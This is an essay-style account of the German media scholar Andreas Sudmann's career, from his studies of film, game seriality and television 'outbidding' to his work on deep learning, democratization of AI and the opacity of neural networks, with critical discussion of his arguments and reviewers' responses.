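# Andreas Sudmann: a German media scholar's path from television studies to machine learning

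## Training and work on film, games and television series, 2000 to 2017

Andreas Sudmann is a German media scholar who wrote on film, computer games and television series before turning to machine learning in the mid-2010s. He teaches as a Privatdozent at Ruhr-Universität Bochum, and since 2020 he has coordinated a research group at the University of Bonn on how artificial intelligence changes the sciences. He is known mainly for treating AI as a subject for media studies, which means studying the data, hardware and institutions behind it as well as what it can do.

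Machine learning is building programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by hand. A neural network is a machine learning model made of many simple connected units, and training changes the strength of the connections. Deep learning uses neural networks with several layers between input and output, as today's chatbots and image generators do.

German media studies (Medienwissenschaft) is a humanities subject that developed largely alongside literary and theatre studies. It keeps some distance from communication studies, which relies on surveys and other social science methods. Its best-known theorist, Friedrich Kittler, called in the 1980s for driving the spirit out of the humanities, a pun on their German name, Geisteswissenschaften, or "sciences of the spirit". He wanted scholars to study typewriters, gramophones and computers as well as meanings. In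 *Serielle Überbietung*, his book on television, Sudmann (2017) remarks that the field seems to have taken up this programme only recently. Sudmann himself follows it up to a point. He argues that the look of a television series can't be separated from the technical and economic operations that produce it, most of which viewers don't see.

Two German academic terms recur in his biography. A habilitation is a qualification after the doctorate, usually earned with a second major thesis, that entitles a scholar to teach a subject independently. A Privatdozent has a habilitation and the right to teach at a university, but does not hold a professorial chair there. The journal spheres translates the title as "adjunct professor" in its author note *Andreas Sudmann*. This can mislead, because a Privatdozent is formally qualified for a full professorship. Many live on fixed-term posts and project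 grants while they apply for one.

*Andreas Sudmann*, a profile by the Bonn group How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?, lists a diploma in social sciences from Hannover (2000) and a doctorate in media and communication studies from Göttingen (2005). Sudmann worked as a research and teaching associate in Göttingen from 2004 to 2013, with a period in Regensburg in 2009 and 2010. He was also acting head of media studies at Göttingen's Centre for Interdisciplinary Media Studies for a time, according to *Andreas Sudmann*, his fellow's page at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Bochum. He then held a postdoctoral post at Freie Universität Berlin from 2013 to 2016, and Bochum awarded him the habilitation in media studies in July 2016. He published much of his earlier work under the name Andreas Jahn-Sudmann, including essays with his two main collaborators of those years,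 Frank Kelleter and Shane Denson.

### Film and computer games

Sudmann's first book, published in 2001, was about Dogme 95, the movement that the Danish directors Lars von Trier and Thomas Vinterberg founded in 1995. Its members signed a pledge to shoot on location with a hand-held camera and to give up special lighting, added music and genre plots. The book's subtitle, in English "Turning away from the constraint of the possible", fits film-makers who refused techniques they could have used. In 2017 he published a study of the opposite habit, always adding more.

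Sudmann published his doctoral thesis as a book in 2006. It is about the politics of representation in contemporary US independent film, that is, how films made outside the big Hollywood studios portray social groups and what those portrayals mean politically. The title borrows that of Shakespeare's *The Taming of the Shrew* and adds a question mark. In 2008 he and Ralf Stockmann edited the volume *Computer Games as a Sociocultural Phenomenon*. Its subtitle, "Games Without Frontiers – War Without Tears", comes from a Peter Gabriel song.

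A large research unit, "Popular Seriality", combined research on television and games. The DFG, Germany's main public funder of university research, financed it from 2010 to 2016, and Frank Kelleter, a scholar of American culture, was its spokesman. The DFG's record of the unit, *Popular Seriality*, describes 15 researchers who wanted to know why serial stories have had such wide appeal since the nineteenth century, and how series affect the way people see social reality. One of the first six projects concerned "outbidding" in American television series. Kelleter applied for its funding, and a University of Göttingen programme shows him and Jahn-Sudmann presenting the project together. Most of the unit's members came from American studies, German studies and ethnology. The DGPuK's *Übersicht DFG Forschungsverbünde Medienwissenschaft* (2023), a list by the German association for communication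 research, counts only one of the unit's 15 projects as media studies and gives Sudmann's name beside it.

In 2013 Kelleter moved from Göttingen to Freie Universität Berlin, as the Einstein Foundation's *Series demand commitment* reports, and Sudmann began work there the same year. He shared his new project, "Digital Seriality", with Shane Denson, a media scholar then at Duke University. *Digital Seriality* (Denson and Jahn-Sudmann 2013) set out its programme. The most obvious game series consist of sequels, prequels and remakes. A single game is serial too, because the player works through levels that repeat a pattern with variations, and programmers assemble the code from reusable pieces. Games also continue stories that run in comics, films and television. *Batman* (1986) took its hero from a comic series and was an early game with save points, which divided play into something like episodes.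 Consoles also form series. Sony numbered its PlayStations upwards, while Microsoft followed the Xbox 360 with the Xbox One.

The harder part of the programme concerns time. Game scholars had argued for years over whether games tell stories or are essentially systems of rules. Jesper Juul, who favoured the second view, noted that theorists of narrative distinguish the time of the events from the time of the telling and the time of reading or watching. He argued that these times are the same in a game, because events happen as the player acts. That would seem to leave no room for the gaps on which serial storytelling depends. Denson and Jahn-Sudmann accept much of this for the moment of play, but note that players spread a long game over several sessions. They argue that continuous play relates to these sessions as a continuous story relates to its weekly episodes. They offer no observations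 of players to support the analogy, but it gives a good reason to look for serial form in games, which game studies had seldom done. The two followed this work with a special issue of the journal *Eludamos* at the end of 2014.

### *Serielle Überbietung*

The habilitation thesis went back to the television project in Göttingen. Überbietung is an auction term. A German dictionary of 1561 defines the verb as offering more for something than someone else does, and the Grimms' dictionary adds the senses of surpassing and overrating. Denson and Jahn-Sudmann translate Überbietung as "one-upmanship" or "outbidding".

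Sudmann defines outbidding as the conspicuous intensification of the aesthetic features that make a series stand out, with the medium's qualities and quantities working together. The definition comes from an essay he and Kelleter published in 2012. He concentrates on American dramas from about 1999 onward, above all *24*, *Lost* and *The Sopranos*, because they carry their plots across episodes and seasons, while older series mostly told a complete story in each episode. Writers of the newer series can therefore draw on everything already told. Viewers remember it too, and Sudmann calls them competent comparatists because they judge each season by how it relates to the last.

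He also chose acclaimed series because outbidding has a poor reputation. Critics usually find it in reality television and action film sequels, where they take it as a sign of a lack of new ideas. Sudmann wants to show that series the same critics praise for their originality use it too. He does not aim to defend outbidding, and he denies that it is the key to innovation in the arts.

In Sudmann's account, an increase counts as outbidding only if it is conspicuous (exponiert), meaning that it appears as an increase. It need not be obvious, announced in publicity or intended by a writer. Whether it is conspicuous depends on how people watch and what they compare. This makes the concept flexible but also hard to refute. Because a scholar may find outbidding that no writer planned and most viewers missed, it is important to say exactly which feature has increased, and compared with what. Sudmann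 recognizes the difficulty, and one of the book's main tasks is to establish when an increase appears conspicuous and when it does not.

Sudmann counts the question of whether qualities can increase among the basic problems of philosophy. A larger cast or a taller building is more of something, but it is much less clear that beauty comes in amounts. He illustrates the problem with Eugène Sue's *Les Mystères de Paris*, a newspaper novel of the 1840s. Its hero, Rudolf, says that it is good to help decent people in need, better to help the weak who struggle with temptation, and best to lead the fallen back to honesty. Sudmann asks whether goodness can really rise by steps and whether one person can outbid another in it. His definition of outbidding does not limit it to either quality or quantity. Quantities matter in it where they affect quality, as when the size of a television screen raises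 the standing of what people watch on it.

The book covers outbidding within a series, where later episodes outdo earlier ones, and between competing series. Sudmann also examines what he calls metaserial effects, or how series reflect on their own form and that of other series. According to a footnote, he developed this plan with Kelleter. He then added a "transserial" level of his own, which extends the study beyond television to other contests over records: the pyramids of Giza, Gothic cathedrals and the race for height among American skyscrapers.

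Serial-killer dramas illustrate the book's terms well, and the competition between them has its own section. The book discusses *Dexter*, *Hannibal* and *The Following*, among other series. The hero of *Dexter* (from 2006) is a single killer, a police blood analyst in Miami who murders murderers. *The Following* (from 2013) increases the number of murderers by giving its killer a cult of disciples who kill for him. The increase in *Hannibal*, from the same year, is qualitative, as its killers arrange their victims' bodies as elaborate works of art. Both are steps between series, and they stand out to viewers who already know *Dexter*. There is also pressure within *Dexter*, because each season needs a new opponent who compares well with the last. The subject also suits a metaserial reading, because a serial killer repeats a pattern with variations, as do the people who write a series about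 him.

Sudmann also treats the series as an experimental procedure. He draws on historical epistemology, the study of how scientific concepts and practices came about, and on media scholars who have used it to ask how repetition can lead to anything new. In a laboratory, researchers run nearly the same trial many times and learn from the run that comes out differently. Makers of television likewise keep the characters and the format, vary something, and see what happens before they write the next instalment. Outbidding is then one rule for choosing the variation, in which they go further with whatever distinguished the last attempt. Kelleter and Jahn-Sudmann (2014) discuss *The Wire*, the HBO drama about Baltimore, in the joint interview *Eine interessante Affinität zwischen dem seriellen Erzählen und dem Thema Politik*. Kelleter observes there that which characters survive has much to do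 with how viewers react while the story is still running, which fits the comparison with experiments. The comparison is limited, though, because a producer who drops a character learns whether the audience stays but has no second audience that saw the other version.

Outbidding also tends to bring about its own end, through saturation, wear or collapse. Sudmann's extreme example is "Germania", the world capital planned by the National Socialists, whose builders claimed that nobody could ever outdo it. Commercial television cannot make such a claim, because a successful series has to continue. Each high point must therefore leave room for another, though the next need not directly exceed it. A late section of the book deals with the reverse, "underbidding".

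Sudmann argues that outbidding predates modern society but took a new form in it. The sociologist Gerhard Schulze had described a "game of increase" as the basic dynamic of present-day society, and Manfred Prisching had located outbidding above all in consumption, where firms simulate novelty when they cannot deliver it. Sudmann objects that outbidding is as much a part of technology and sport as of consumption, and that neither author pays enough attention to history. Ancient rhetoric already had a name, aemulatio, for the attempt to equal or surpass a model, and in the first century the Roman teacher Quintilian insisted that nothing grows by imitation alone. Sudmann cites Quintilian as a counterexample to the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who ties the will to outbid to the modern cult of genius. He still distinguishes between the periods, and associates modern outbidding with bourgeois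 society, secularisation, a new idea of progress, and the growing importance of series, experiments and statistics.

The most pointed argument in the opening chapters is about critics. In the 1940s, Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer attacked the culture industry as a whole. Few people do so now, and scholars have found something to value in nearly every kind of popular culture. Sudmann calls this condition "post-ideology-critical". Critics still object to single features, and outbidding is a favourite target. He suggests that complaints about it let people voice a vague unease with capitalism without giving reasons. This shrewd suggestion would explain why critics so seldom say exactly what is wrong with a sequel that does more of the same, but he does not test it with a survey of reviews.

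### The debate on "quality TV"

American critics and scholars had long used the label "quality TV" for series they ranked above the rest. Sudmann's (2017) chapter *Diskurs und Serie als Akteure kultureller Arbeit* starts from Robert J. Thompson's 1996 definition, according to which quality television is "best defined by what it is not", namely regular television. Such a definition itself gives a series value by placing it above others. Schwaab (2024), in *Alte und neue Wirklichkeiten der Serie*, also finds Thompson's account rather judgemental, but adds that the kind of series it described now dominates, above all on streaming services such as Netflix.

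In the 2014 interview, Kelleter and Jahn-Sudmann decline to say whether the new series deserve the name. Kelleter argues that the label exists and itself affects how television tells stories. He attributes the change since the late 1990s partly to money. Cable channels can survive on a smaller, selected audience, make 12 or 13 episodes a season and worry less about advertisers. Jahn-Sudmann recalls that people had announced golden ages before, as early as television's first years, when Shakespeare and Ibsen were broadcast live. Both are sceptical of comparisons with novels and films. They say that the long interwoven plots come from soap opera and that *The Wire* is less of an epic than its admirers claim. Jahn-Sudmann adds that viewers want some repetition even when the makers try to innovate.

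He then turns to political drama and describes what the book would call outbidding between series, though he does not use the word. *The West Wing* and *House of Cards* both take the viewer into the back rooms of Washington. He says *The West Wing* shows that things there are quite different from what we had imagined, while *House of Cards* shows that they are far worse. He also notes that the makers of *House of Cards* used a cinema camera with 6K resolution, an example of a number used as a mark of distinction.

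The book applies actor-network theory to this debate. In that theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour helped to found, an "actor" is anything that makes a difference to what happens, whether or not it has intentions. Sudmann counts the series, the talk about quality, archives, technical infrastructure and even geography as actors. He quotes Kelleter on *The Wire*. Its makers included descriptions of what kind of series it was in the show itself, and reviewers and scholars then repeated them. On this view, nobody can examine the series separately from its reputation.

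Oliver Fahle, a media scholar at Bochum, praises the book in his foreword as an original and far-reaching reflection on the television series, useful even to architects and natural scientists. Fahle was close to the work, since he taught at the university that had just awarded the habilitation, and Sudmann builds on Fahle's thesis that seriality can detach itself from narrative.

In the interview, Jahn-Sudmann also mentions a subject related to his later work, Netflix's use of big-data analyses to estimate how likely *House of Cards* was to succeed. Netflix found a broad audience with quite different reasons for watching, including some viewers drawn only by the director, David Fincher. By 2017 the book had a section on original programming, streaming and machine learning, and Sudmann had already published a first essay on deep learning.

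## The turn to machine learning and the volume with Christoph Engemann, 2015 to 2019

Sudmann's first essay on deep learning, "Deep Learning als dokumentarische Praxis" ("Deep learning as documentary practice"), appeared in the journal *Sprache und Literatur*, but its date is uncertain. The Bonn group How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science? lists it under 2015, in volume 46, but Sudmann cited it in 2020 as part of volume 48, from 2017. Both entries give pages 155 to 170, so they must refer to the same essay. His earliest firmly dated text on the subject is a newspaper article, "Wenn die Maschinen mit der Sprache spielen" ("When the machines play with language"), which the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed on 2 November 2016, a few months after he received his habilitation for the work on television.

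The essay's title puts a machine learning technique under a heading from film studies. The two are connected because neural networks learn from photographs, sound recordings and texts, which documentary film-makers also use. Sudmann and three colleagues later referred readers to the newspaper article for the event usually taken as the start of the present boom. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs compete at recognizing what photographs show. The team used a deep neural network and beat the other approaches by a wide margin. Few researchers had expected this, since most had long thought neural networks unpromising.

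Sudmann comes closest to explaining the turn in a 2017 project description on his fellow's page at CAIS, where he writes that AI increasingly determines digital culture on the internet and that deep learning is booming. Any media scholar could have given that reason, but Sudmann had a head start because his book on television already dealt with the algorithms Netflix uses to recommend programmes. His fellowship project concerned the company OpenAI and the opacity of neural networks, and he was preparing a larger volume at about the same time.

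### *Machine Learning* (2018)

Sudmann edited *Machine Learning* (2018) with Christoph Engemann, a media scholar at the Bauhaus University Weimar. Engemann specialises in the social changes that digitalisation brings about, according to a short profile by the media art organisation Werkleitz. He had already co-edited a book on the internet of things. The publisher, transcript, presents the volume as the first overview in German of the media, infrastructures and history on which machine learning depends. In their introduction, the editors argue that historians of science had hardly begun to study the new AI, and that most publications dealt with applications and neglected the social, ethical and economic consequences.

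Engemann and Sudmann arranged 15 chapters in four parts and added two interviews. The first part covers theories of knowledge and precursors, including the notation Charles Babbage devised in the nineteenth century to describe machines. The second is about ideas of learning machines, from the saying "I'm not a machine" to fears that education policymakers will lose control of schooling. The third is about data and the people who work with them. The fourth covers materials and aesthetics, with chapters on computer-generated music, robots that learn to walk, and the Turing test in cinema.

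The chapters on data are among the most concrete. Jutta Weber writes about the "disposition matrix", a database that combines American lists of people to be targeted in the war on terror. When officials merge and filter these lists, they lose the record of how and why people were linked. Weber argues that neither a sharper definition of terrorism nor better software would fix this, because the method does not use causal explanation to begin with. Lev Manovich, whose chapter Engemann translated, describes how companies such as Spotify analyse everything they offer online. He objects to calling such systems "algorithms" because, he argues, an algorithm is a series of steps that a person can follow, and people can seldom follow the steps by which a machine learning system reaches a result.

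### Engemann on training data

Engemann's chapter is about the people who label training data. In supervised learning, the usual commercial method at the time, a network trains on examples that people have labeled with the right answers. Image recognition can require millions of pictures, each with a label and often a box drawn around the object. Companies pay click workers to do this labeling, but they also get their customers to do it. Website visitors who complete Google's reCAPTCHA pick out traffic signs in street photographs, which shows that they are human and also labels the photographs. Facebook invited its users to name the faces in their pictures, and face recognition networks could then learn from the names.

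People labelling pictures disagree or click carelessly, so companies compare many answers and take an average. Engemann calls this a statistically organized distrust. He also notes that the companies publish their learning methods quite freely, partly to attract good researchers, but keep most of their labelling procedures secret.

The theoretical part of the chapter is about the index, a term from the theory of signs for a sign with a real connection to what it stands for, as smoke has to fire. Words and strings of data have no such connection to things. Engemann argues that the labeller supplies it. A person with a body and everyday experience looked at the picture and tied the word to it, and the data set preserves a trace of that act. A network that later seems to recognize a bus by itself relies on thousands of these acts, which is why the chapter is called "Recursions over bodies".

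This account explains well where the apparent autonomy of these systems comes from, though it explains the link between word and thing better than it explains accuracy. Averaging labels removes individual mistakes but keeps any prejudice that the labellers share. Engemann also sees a political problem, because neither states nor civil society had controlled how companies chose and checked labellers, although discriminatory results were common. Rainer Mühlhoff went further in *Menschengestützte Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), "Human-supported artificial intelligence", arguing that people and machines form a single network and that the intelligence usually credited to the computer belongs to the whole network. Language models now learn mainly from unlabelled text, but companies still pay people to write and rate answers for them.

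### A media revolution?

In his chapter for the volume, "Szenarien des Postdigitalen" ("Scenarios of the postdigital"), Sudmann argues that deep learning is a media revolution and leads to a "postdigital" information technology.

He starts from the difference between neural networks and symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write down knowledge and rules of inference. Researchers had worked out the foundations of neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s, so Sudmann has to explain why the revolution came so late. He attributes the delay largely to hardware. Graphics processors, or GPUs, are chips made mainly for computer games, where they calculate many points of an image at once. An ordinary processor does far less in parallel and loses time moving numbers to and from memory. Neural networks mostly require multiplications and additions that can run side by side, so they suit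 graphics chips well. The Toronto team of 2012 used such chips. The games industry, whose consoles Sudmann had written about, had thus paid for equipment that the neglected field of neural network research turned out to need.

The last step concerns how networks process information. A digital device works with separate states, usually two, while an analog device works with continuously varying quantities, like the height of mercury in a thermometer. Sudmann holds that neural networks rest on a model of neurons that work in parallel, and not in principle on binary switching. He finds the operations of these neurons "rather" analog than digital, and this is what he means by postdigital.

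A small example makes the difference clear. An AND gate, one of the basic circuits of a digital chip, has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 only if both are 1. An artificial neuron can receive 0.9 and 0.3. It multiplies each by a weight, say 0.8 and −0.5, and adds a constant, say 0.1:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.1 = 0.67

A common type of neuron passes on the sum if it is positive and otherwise gives 0, so the output here is 0.67. If the second input rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the output falls to 0.62. If training changes the second weight from −0.5 to −0.4, the original inputs give 0.70. Learning consists of many such small changes to the weights, whereas the gate has no intermediate values and nothing to adjust.

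But the contrast is not absolute. With two weights of 1 and a constant of −1, the same neuron behaves exactly like the AND gate if its inputs are only zeros and ones. The first model of such networks, devised by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943, was also quite digital. Its neurons either fired or didn't, and McCulloch and Pitts described them in the algebra of logic.

A more serious difficulty is that nearly all neural networks run on digital chips, including the graphics processors that Sudmann emphasizes. Such a chip cannot hold 0.67 as a continuous quantity. With eight bits for the numbers between 0 and 1, it stores 10101100, which stands for 172/256, or about 0.672. More bits reduce the error, but the stored values still change in steps, and logic gates carry out every multiplication.

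The best defence comes from Sudmann's own interview with the computer scientist Roland Memisevic, at the end of the volume. Memisevic considers the digital hardware inessential, since a network could also run on analog hardware. He adds that a network often represents something by the joint activity of many neurons, which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. He finds this analog in a way, though the computer encodes the numbers digitally. On this view Sudmann is describing the model rather than the chip, which is legitimate. Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that, strictly speaking, no machine has only separate states, since everything really moves continuously, but that it is useful to think of some machines that way. Whether a machine counts as digital would then depend on the level of description, and the same may be true of "analog".

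But by this defence, programs for weather forecasting and bridge design would also be postdigital, since they have calculated with continuous quantities on digital computers for decades, and nobody calls them that. Sudmann would have to say how neural networks differ from these programs. The most likely differences are that networks learn from examples and spread information over many units, and neither has much to do with the analog. Working in parallel doesn't make a network analog either, since a graphics processor is both parallel and digital. The argument also includes the chips in its explanation of the revolution but leaves them out of its explanation of the postdigital. Memisevic adds that during training, fewer and fewer neurons may respond to a given input. In the extreme case, a single neuron responds to each input and works like a symbol, so a network can move towards the symbolic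 representation that Sudmann contrasts it with.

### Dotzler's return to Turing

Bernhard Dotzler takes the opposite view in the chapter printed just before Sudmann's. He sees the AI of the 2010s as a return to the field's roots, not a new paradigm. In his account, Turing took the decisive step when he put aside the question of whether machines can think and asked instead for working systems that behave intelligently. Turing's theoretical machine of 1936 needs only three operations, reading, writing and moving along a tape, and Dotzler finds that today's systems still rely on them. The storage has grown, along with the number of sensors that feed it. He does allow for one change, which is that machines now read and write less for people and increasingly for other machines.

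Dotzler is right that a neural network on a digital computer calculates nothing that a Turing machine could not calculate, given enough time and tape. Turing had also proposed in 1950 to build something like a child's mind and teach it, so even the learning is not entirely new. But by Dotzler's standard, nothing important has happened in computing since 1936, not even the personal computer or the web. Whether a change in media is a revolution depends on what people can do with the media and who controls them, which can't be determined from a list of elementary operations. Sudmann's argument from the late arrival of cheap parallel hardware is stronger than his argument from the analog neuron.

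The two men went on to edit the book series *KI-Kritik / AI Critique* with Anna Tuschling, according to the editorial in its fifth volume, Groß and Jordan's *KI-Realitäten*. Sudmann kept to his thesis. In February 2022 he gave a lecture in the Luxembourg pavilion at the world exhibition in Dubai, according to the Bonn group's *News & Events*. *A media revolution* describes neural networks as a "quasi-analog" information technology and questions the assumption that modern AI continues the digital revolution. The new adjective is better than "postdigital" because it implies only a resemblance to analog technology. "Postdigital" suggests that the digital era is over, which is hard to maintain of a technology that runs on digital chips and learns from digital files.

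### What the reviewers said

Dawid Kasprowicz reviewed the volume in 2019 together with two other books on learning machines. He found the passages on graphics hardware and the attempt at a media history rewarding, but thought that Sudmann had not defined the concept of a media revolution well enough. He therefore suspected that the revolutionary effect lay only in impressive demonstrations of the technology. The criticism is fair. A definition would have to say what changed in earlier revolutions, such as printing, and show the same kind of change in machine learning. Kasprowicz also regretted that the other contributors seldom took up the dispute between Sudmann and Dotzler. He valued the book's range and its interviews, which showed work that outsiders rarely see.

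Britta Schinzel (2019), a mathematician and computer scientist, was more critical. In her review, *Christoph Engemann, Andreas Sudmann (Hg.): „Machine Learning"*, she complains that the techniques become somewhat clear only in the interviews, and then only for deep learning. The book does not explain support vector machines, which separate classes of data geometrically, or decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. A reader who knows only deep learning may therefore think that all machine learning is opaque, although a person can follow a decision tree's steps and reproduce its result. Schinzel also found the historical and philosophical parts familiar, though the editors claimed to be filling a gap. Historians had by then written a good deal about early AI, but much less about the networks of the 2010s.

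She reports at length on the interviews. Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in deep learning who directed the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, told Sudmann that his most important tools were still pen, pencil and a board. He credited his creativity to conversation with colleagues and academic freedom, and compared his students to cats, which have minds of their own and won't be fenced in. Memisevic called artificial neural networks a very coarse abstraction of the brain. He said that a closer imitation would be extremely complex, and that the coarse one already learns well. Through these conversations, Sudmann began to study how AI researchers work, as well as the machines they build.

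### The journal issue of 2019

Kasprowicz's review appeared in issue 21 of the *Zeitschrift für Medienwissenschaft*, a leading German journal of media studies. The issue was devoted to "Künstliche Intelligenzen" (artificial intelligences), and Sudmann edited it with Christoph Ernst, Irina Kaldrack and Jens Schröter, later a colleague in the Bonn research group.

In their introduction, the four editors note that media scholars had quickly accepted the internet as a subject but long left AI at the margins. They argue that this no longer makes sense, because AI and media depend on each other. Training neural networks takes huge numbers of images, texts and sounds, while films, advertisements and news reports shape what people expect of AI. The editors cite Sudmann's chapter for the contrast between neural networks and symbolic AI, but they treat the contrast as idealised and do not repeat his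 claim of a revolution. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had combined machine learning with stored knowledge and logical inference.

The editors ask media scholars to distinguish what people imagine about AI from what engineers and workers actually build. An old example of the difference is the chess-playing "Turk" of 1769, an automaton with a man hidden inside. Some services sold as AI also rely on concealed human labour. The editors therefore want research to look beyond the closed workings of the network to the organisations and infrastructures behind it. They take up the sociologist Susan Leigh Star's proposal to replace the Turing test with a "Durkheim test", named after the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. To pass the Turing test, a machine must be mistaken for a person in conversation. Star wanted to judge a system by how useful it is to a community in its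 common work, and by whether it can change and take in several points of view.

Media theorists in Kittler's tradition had defined media by the functions of storing, transmitting and processing. The editors ask what AI adds to these functions, and what becomes of the concept of a medium when a medium produces content as well as carrying it. They also ask whether AI might have forms of intelligence that don't fit a human-centred idea of intelligence. They expect AI to become a tool of the discipline as well as a subject, and note that scholars already disagreed about using it to analyse large collections of data.

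## Black boxes, OpenAI and the democratization of AI, 2017 to 2019

Sudmann held his fellowship at CAIS in Bochum from May to October 2017. His CAIS project description, *Deep Learning as a Black Box, “OpenAI” and the Internet*, covers both black boxes and OpenAI. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot see or do not understand. OpenAI was then a young non-profit research company that claimed to be working to democratize AI. The two subjects are connected because a company can publish all its code without anyone understanding the network it has built.

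CAIS also funded an international conference in Bochum in 2018, where media scholars met people who work on neural networks, including Memisevic and Christoph von der Malsburg. HfG Karlsruhe, a university of arts and design, announced an event on the same theme. The announcement included a question that also concerned Sudmann in his published work, namely how anyone can explore the politics of machine learning if many computer scientists find neural networks opaque.

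The conference led to a 19-chapter volume, *The Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, which opened the series *AI Critique* in 2019. Sudmann worked on it while moving between short appointments. *How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?* lists a visiting professorship in Marburg in 2018/19 and a fellowship in 2019 at the International Research Center for Cultural Studies (IFK) in Vienna.

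### Access and control

In *The Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, Sudmann (2019) calls the term democratization both vague and concrete. In the introduction, he defines it broadly as putting into practice an ethic of political information, criticism and social responsibility, along with a political culture that is participatory, inclusive and critical of authority. People can attempt this with a whole society or with one part of it, such as a technology. He adds that demanding a democratization of AI implies that AI is inherently undemocratic, or at least tends to be.

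It would be hard to hold a company to that definition. Sudmann later makes a more useful distinction between access and control, with reference to an article by Lomonaco and Ziosi. Technology companies usually use "democratization" to mean access. Microsoft wanted to put AI into the hands of "every person and every organization", and Google gave outsiders free software and computing power. Sudmann points out that the companies gain from this, because outside developers improve their tools at little cost and Google expects researchers who use its resources to publish their results. Democratization in his sense also requires control, which means that people outside the company can intervene in what it does. A hospital that downloads a free program has access but no say in which data the company collects or what it builds next.

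Sudmann leaves open whether control would work through state supervision or by other means. But he says that a company calling for democratic AI must in principle accept limits on its own sovereignty, and he takes the companies' enthusiasm as a sign of how little the idea threatens them. That is a reasonable suspicion, though a company may also welcome a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its rivals more.

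Several contributors show that access to AI does not bring control over it. Axel Volmar writes about voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which have spread AI by "sheer mass exposure". They are convenient, but they give companies and surveillance states recordings of their users' voices. Alexander Monea finds that attempts to make image recognition work for people with darker skin either exaggerate features such as hair texture and lip size or, as in Google Photos, remove race from the system altogether. The legal scholar Christian Djeffal comes closest to explaining how control could work. He argues that constitutional law calls for democratizing AI, and he looks for the points in the technology, its social use and its governance where people can make decisions. For example, an automated decision by a public authority has legal force because people gave it that force, and they could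 choose not to.

### Below the interface

Sudmann's own chapter on OpenAI first appeared in the journal *Digital Culture & Society* in 2018, and he revised it for the volume as *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence* (Sudmann 2019). He is interested in what he calls the "infra-medial conditions" of AI, the media and infrastructures that produce it but that its users normally don't see, such as code, training data and hardware. Most scholars who write about media politics have mass media such as newspapers and television in mind.

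Sudmann distinguishes intermediaries, which pass something on unchanged, from mediators, which alter it. The distinction comes from Latour, whose actor-network theory Sudmann had already applied to television. A cable that delivers a photograph intact is an intermediary, while a worker who has to label the photograph as a protest or a riot is a mediator. For Sudmann, everything that helps to shape AI is a mediator and matters politically, but only some mediators are also media in the narrower sense of storing, processing or transmitting information. He prefers not to fix the boundary because he finds "medium" more useful as a flexible term.

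This approach draws attention to things users overlook, but it gives little help in deciding which matter most. It works best with a concrete comparison. Sudmann describes a network that learned from hundreds of thousands of short video clips instead of photographs and began to recognize fairly complex actions and gestures. The choice between still and moving images, an old subject of media studies, affected what the machine could learn.

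Sudmann doesn't apply one political theory to all of AI. He notes that those who build autonomous weapons have a strong interest in hiding how they make them, while a debate on the future of work may need full transparency. He would begin by studying how AI becomes a political matter, including how computer scientists see it.

### How black is the box?

The term "black box" can refer to an aircraft's recorder, which preserves what happened, or to a device whose workings are hidden. Sudmann discusses the second meaning using the example of Deep Patient, a program built by researchers at Mount Sinai hospital in New York. It predicted diseases from patients' data and was surprisingly good at finding early signs of schizophrenia. The researchers could not explain how it did this, and a doctor needs reasons before treating someone.

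Sudmann considers this problem real but overstated. The mathematics of deep learning is fairly straightforward, and he cites Memisevic's remark that engineers can measure everything in an artificial network, which nobody can do with a brain. Engineers have trouble understanding how so many neurons work together. He therefore rejects the mystery surrounding deep learning but accepts that its opacity has political consequences.

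He also asks whether the theorist Alexander Galloway's idea of the black box fits neural networks. Galloway had argued that today's black boxes are defined almost entirely by their inputs and outputs and reveal nothing else. Sudmann objects that in unsupervised learning a network trains without given outputs. This objection fails because such a network still produces outputs, for instance when it sorts pictures into groups, and lacks only the right answers to compare them with. Sudmann is more convincing when he follows the sociologist Michel Callon, who held that people can and sometimes must open a black box, and that they then find many new actors inside. In the case of AI, Sudmann says, these include laws, institutions and environmental conditions as well as the algorithm.

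Sudmann then examines three attempts to make networks understandable. The first, LIME, is a program by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin that tests a network without looking inside it. Suppose a network rates the film review "superb acting, horrible plot" at 0.40, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. LIME deletes words and runs the altered reviews through the network. If the rating rises to 0.85 without "horrible", that word had lowered it by 0.45. If it falls to 0.10 when "superb" is deleted instead, "superb" had raised it by 0.30. LIME makes many such variations and fits a simple formula to the results, but the formula holds only for reviews close to the original. Sudmann objects that this picks out the important words but doesn't reveal the reasoning that connects them to the rating.

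DeepDream, which Google engineers introduced in 2015, keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes a picture step by step to strengthen the patterns the network detects in it, whereas training changes the weights to correct the network's answers. In one example, a picture of a pizza fills up with small dog faces. Sudmann concludes from these pictures that the network relies partly on visual features that people recognize, and that it may also use details that people ignore. He doubts that DeepDream makes AI more democratic, but he values it as an aesthetic way to think about AI's opacity.

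The third, the Pointing and Justification model, came from Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. It learns from two sets of data, one about what a picture shows and one about why an answer is right. Asked whether a person in a picture is flying, it can answer no, give the reason that their feet are on the ground, and mark the evidence in the picture. Sudmann argues that the model still cannot explain its own internal operations. He concludes that it is misleading to speak of explainable AI, because deep learning provides only correlations, while laws and regulations need causal explanations.

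This conclusion confuses what a network learns with what people can learn about the network. A network learns correlations from its data, but deleting a word and watching the rating change is an experiment that shows what causes the network's answer. Ribeiro and his colleagues demonstrated the difference with a classifier they had deliberately trained badly, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME highlighted the snow, so users learned why the classifier gave its answers even though it had not learned what makes an animal a wolf. Someone who has been refused a loan by a bank's program may need this kind of information in court. Sudmann's doubts apply better to the Pointing and Justification model. It learned to justify its answers from justifications that people had written, so it may give a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer.

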